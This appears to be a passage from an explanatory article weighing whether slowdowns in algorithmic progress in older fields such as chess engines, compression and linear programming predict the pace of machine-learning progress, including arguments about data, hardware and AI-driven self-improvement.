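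Hardware has the strongest influence. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits GPUs, whereas an LSTM must process them in order. Larger budgets also raise the measured gain. Training budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs rose by 63 percent a year. If the same relationship held, the advantage would rise by 27 percent a year if budgets doubled annually, and would stop rising if budgets stopped growing. Ho therefore now thinks it less likely that AI systems could speed up their own development without more hardware.

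Of the five causes, a limit on computing power is therefore the most likely to slow the measured progress of large models. Researchers could test for this by training models at the same fixed budget every year. If those models kept improving while the estimated progress of the largest models slowed, the limit on computing power would be the cause.

### Arguments for the analogy

People who use older fields as a guide point to the pattern of gains in the speedrun. Contributions that METR rated as shallow or moderate made training 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. One of them adopted a new software library and cut training time by 30 percent. The largest gains came early, and later ones needed more work, as happened in mixed-integer programming once CPLEX's developers had used up the published ideas.

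Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* argues that if AI research resembles work on chess engines, the Stockfish record is weak evidence against runaway self-improvement, because the estimated returns to research are slightly below one. The article gives more weight to chess than to the estimates for machine learning because the chess data are much better. Like Hanson, it suggests that software progress has depended on faster hardware, in which case better software alone might not sustain an acceleration.

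Gundlach also expects improvements in the speedrun to run out eventually, as they do in other tightly constrained tasks, and gives Rubik's Cube records as an example. But he sees room for large gains before then, especially if entrants can change the architecture more radically.

### Arguments against it

The most basic objection is that machine learning has no fixed problem statement. Hernandez and Brown compared their measure with how computer scientists measure sorting, but noted that sorting has a clearer measure of difficulty. Sorting a million names is the same problem in 2026 as it was in 1960, whereas the language tasks that people care about keep changing. OpenAI added that measuring efficiency at a fixed target misses the first achievement of a capability, which may take it from impossible to merely expensive. Holding the target fixed, as the speedrun does, allows comparison with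 older fields, but a GPT-2-sized model is far from what developers now want to build.

Answers in machine learning are also approximate. A program that returns an almost sorted list has failed, but a language model with a slightly higher error is still useful, so developers can accept a small loss of capability to save computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capability of a larger model, BERT, with 3 percent of its training computation. The 3 percent leaves out the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned from. Some catch-up progress therefore depends on someone else having already trained a bigger model, which has no parallel in sorting or matrix multiplication.

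The third difference is learning from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Its author, Beren Millidge, bases this on experience and gives no detailed evidence. Patel and Han later tested the idea. Replacing the oldest text collection with the newest helped as much as using 12.0 times the computation, and replacing the oldest model design with the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times. If these gains were independent, making both changes would be equivalent to about 44 times the computation. It was equivalent to only about 15 times, so the gains overlap.

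Gundlach disagrees about the cause. He thinks better text of the same length accounted for only a two- to fourfold gain, and the rest came from more effective use of text, such as training once on a large collection instead of many times on a small one. He finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Patel and Han warn that large models probably benefit less from careful selection of text, because they have the capacity to learn from poor text as well.

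The disagreement matters for forecasting a slowdown. Patel and Han mostly tested collections selected from the same archive of web pages, and they describe the gains as using up a finite stock. If nothing replaced that stock, progress could slow for a reason that doesn't apply to sorting or chess. Two replies suggest that the effect would be limited. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, notes that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training on different selections and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined ways a data shortage could stop AI progress from accelerating, and concluded that it would slow the process but not stop it.

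Forethought also objects that the supply of ideas in machine learning may grow with computing power. In the simple model of drawing ideas at random, the pool stays the same and improvements become rarer. If each increase in scale makes new designs worthwhile, a growing budget keeps adding to the pool. It also makes good designs easier to recognise, because even a badly built Transformer now beats an LSTM by a wide margin. If so, the history of small models is weak evidence of what larger ones will make possible. Forethought notes that past progress at a fixed budget was slower than people thought, which is a reason to expect less, but that future scales may offer more ideas than past ones did.

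Finally, machine learning is a young field. An observer of linear programming in the mid-1980s would have missed most of its progress. Machine learning has had one major change of architecture for language since 2012, and one case is too few to estimate how often such changes happen. Supporters of the analogy can answer that older fields went through the same early stage, but that does not show how long the stage lasts.

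### The closest match

Of the mature fields, chess engines resemble machine learning most. The table compares four fields on the features that matter for interpreting a slowdown.

| Feature of machine learning | Chess engines | Text compression | Linear programming | Matrix multiplication exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small gains | yes | yes | yes | from 1990 to 2024 |
| Rising effort | yes | no sign before 2026 | yes, by number of authors | unclear |
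| Tests that lose sensitivity | yes, through draws | no | partly | no |
| Gains from training on data | since 2020 | yes | no | no |
| Hardware changes the best method | partly | prize rules prevent it | yes | no |
| No proven limit near the record | yes | yes | yes | claimed limit at the record |

Stockfish gained about 54 percent a year on fixed hardware between 2013 and 2021, and small language models have gained about 57 to 61 percent a year, although the similarity may be a coincidence. In both fields, ordinary scores can level off while the programs keep improving. Testers can still measure the improvement by comparing how much computation programs need to reach the same performance.

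Chess differs from machine learning in having fixed rules and a definite result for every position under perfect play, and an engine can generate its own training games. Compression is a better comparison for the dependence on human text. Its progress was slow up to 2024, but that turned out not to mean that a limit was near. Sorting and matrix multiplication are the least similar, because their answers are exact and mathematicians can prove lower bounds on how fast the number of operations grows with input size.

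The biggest difference from chess is the role of computing budgets. Stockfish's gains appear in matches on a single ordinary computer, while much of the measured progress in large language models depends on training runs whose computation grew about fourfold a year. Steady progress in chess is therefore some evidence that research on small models can keep producing gains for a long time, but much weaker evidence that the largest models would keep improving at their present pace once spending on computation levels off.
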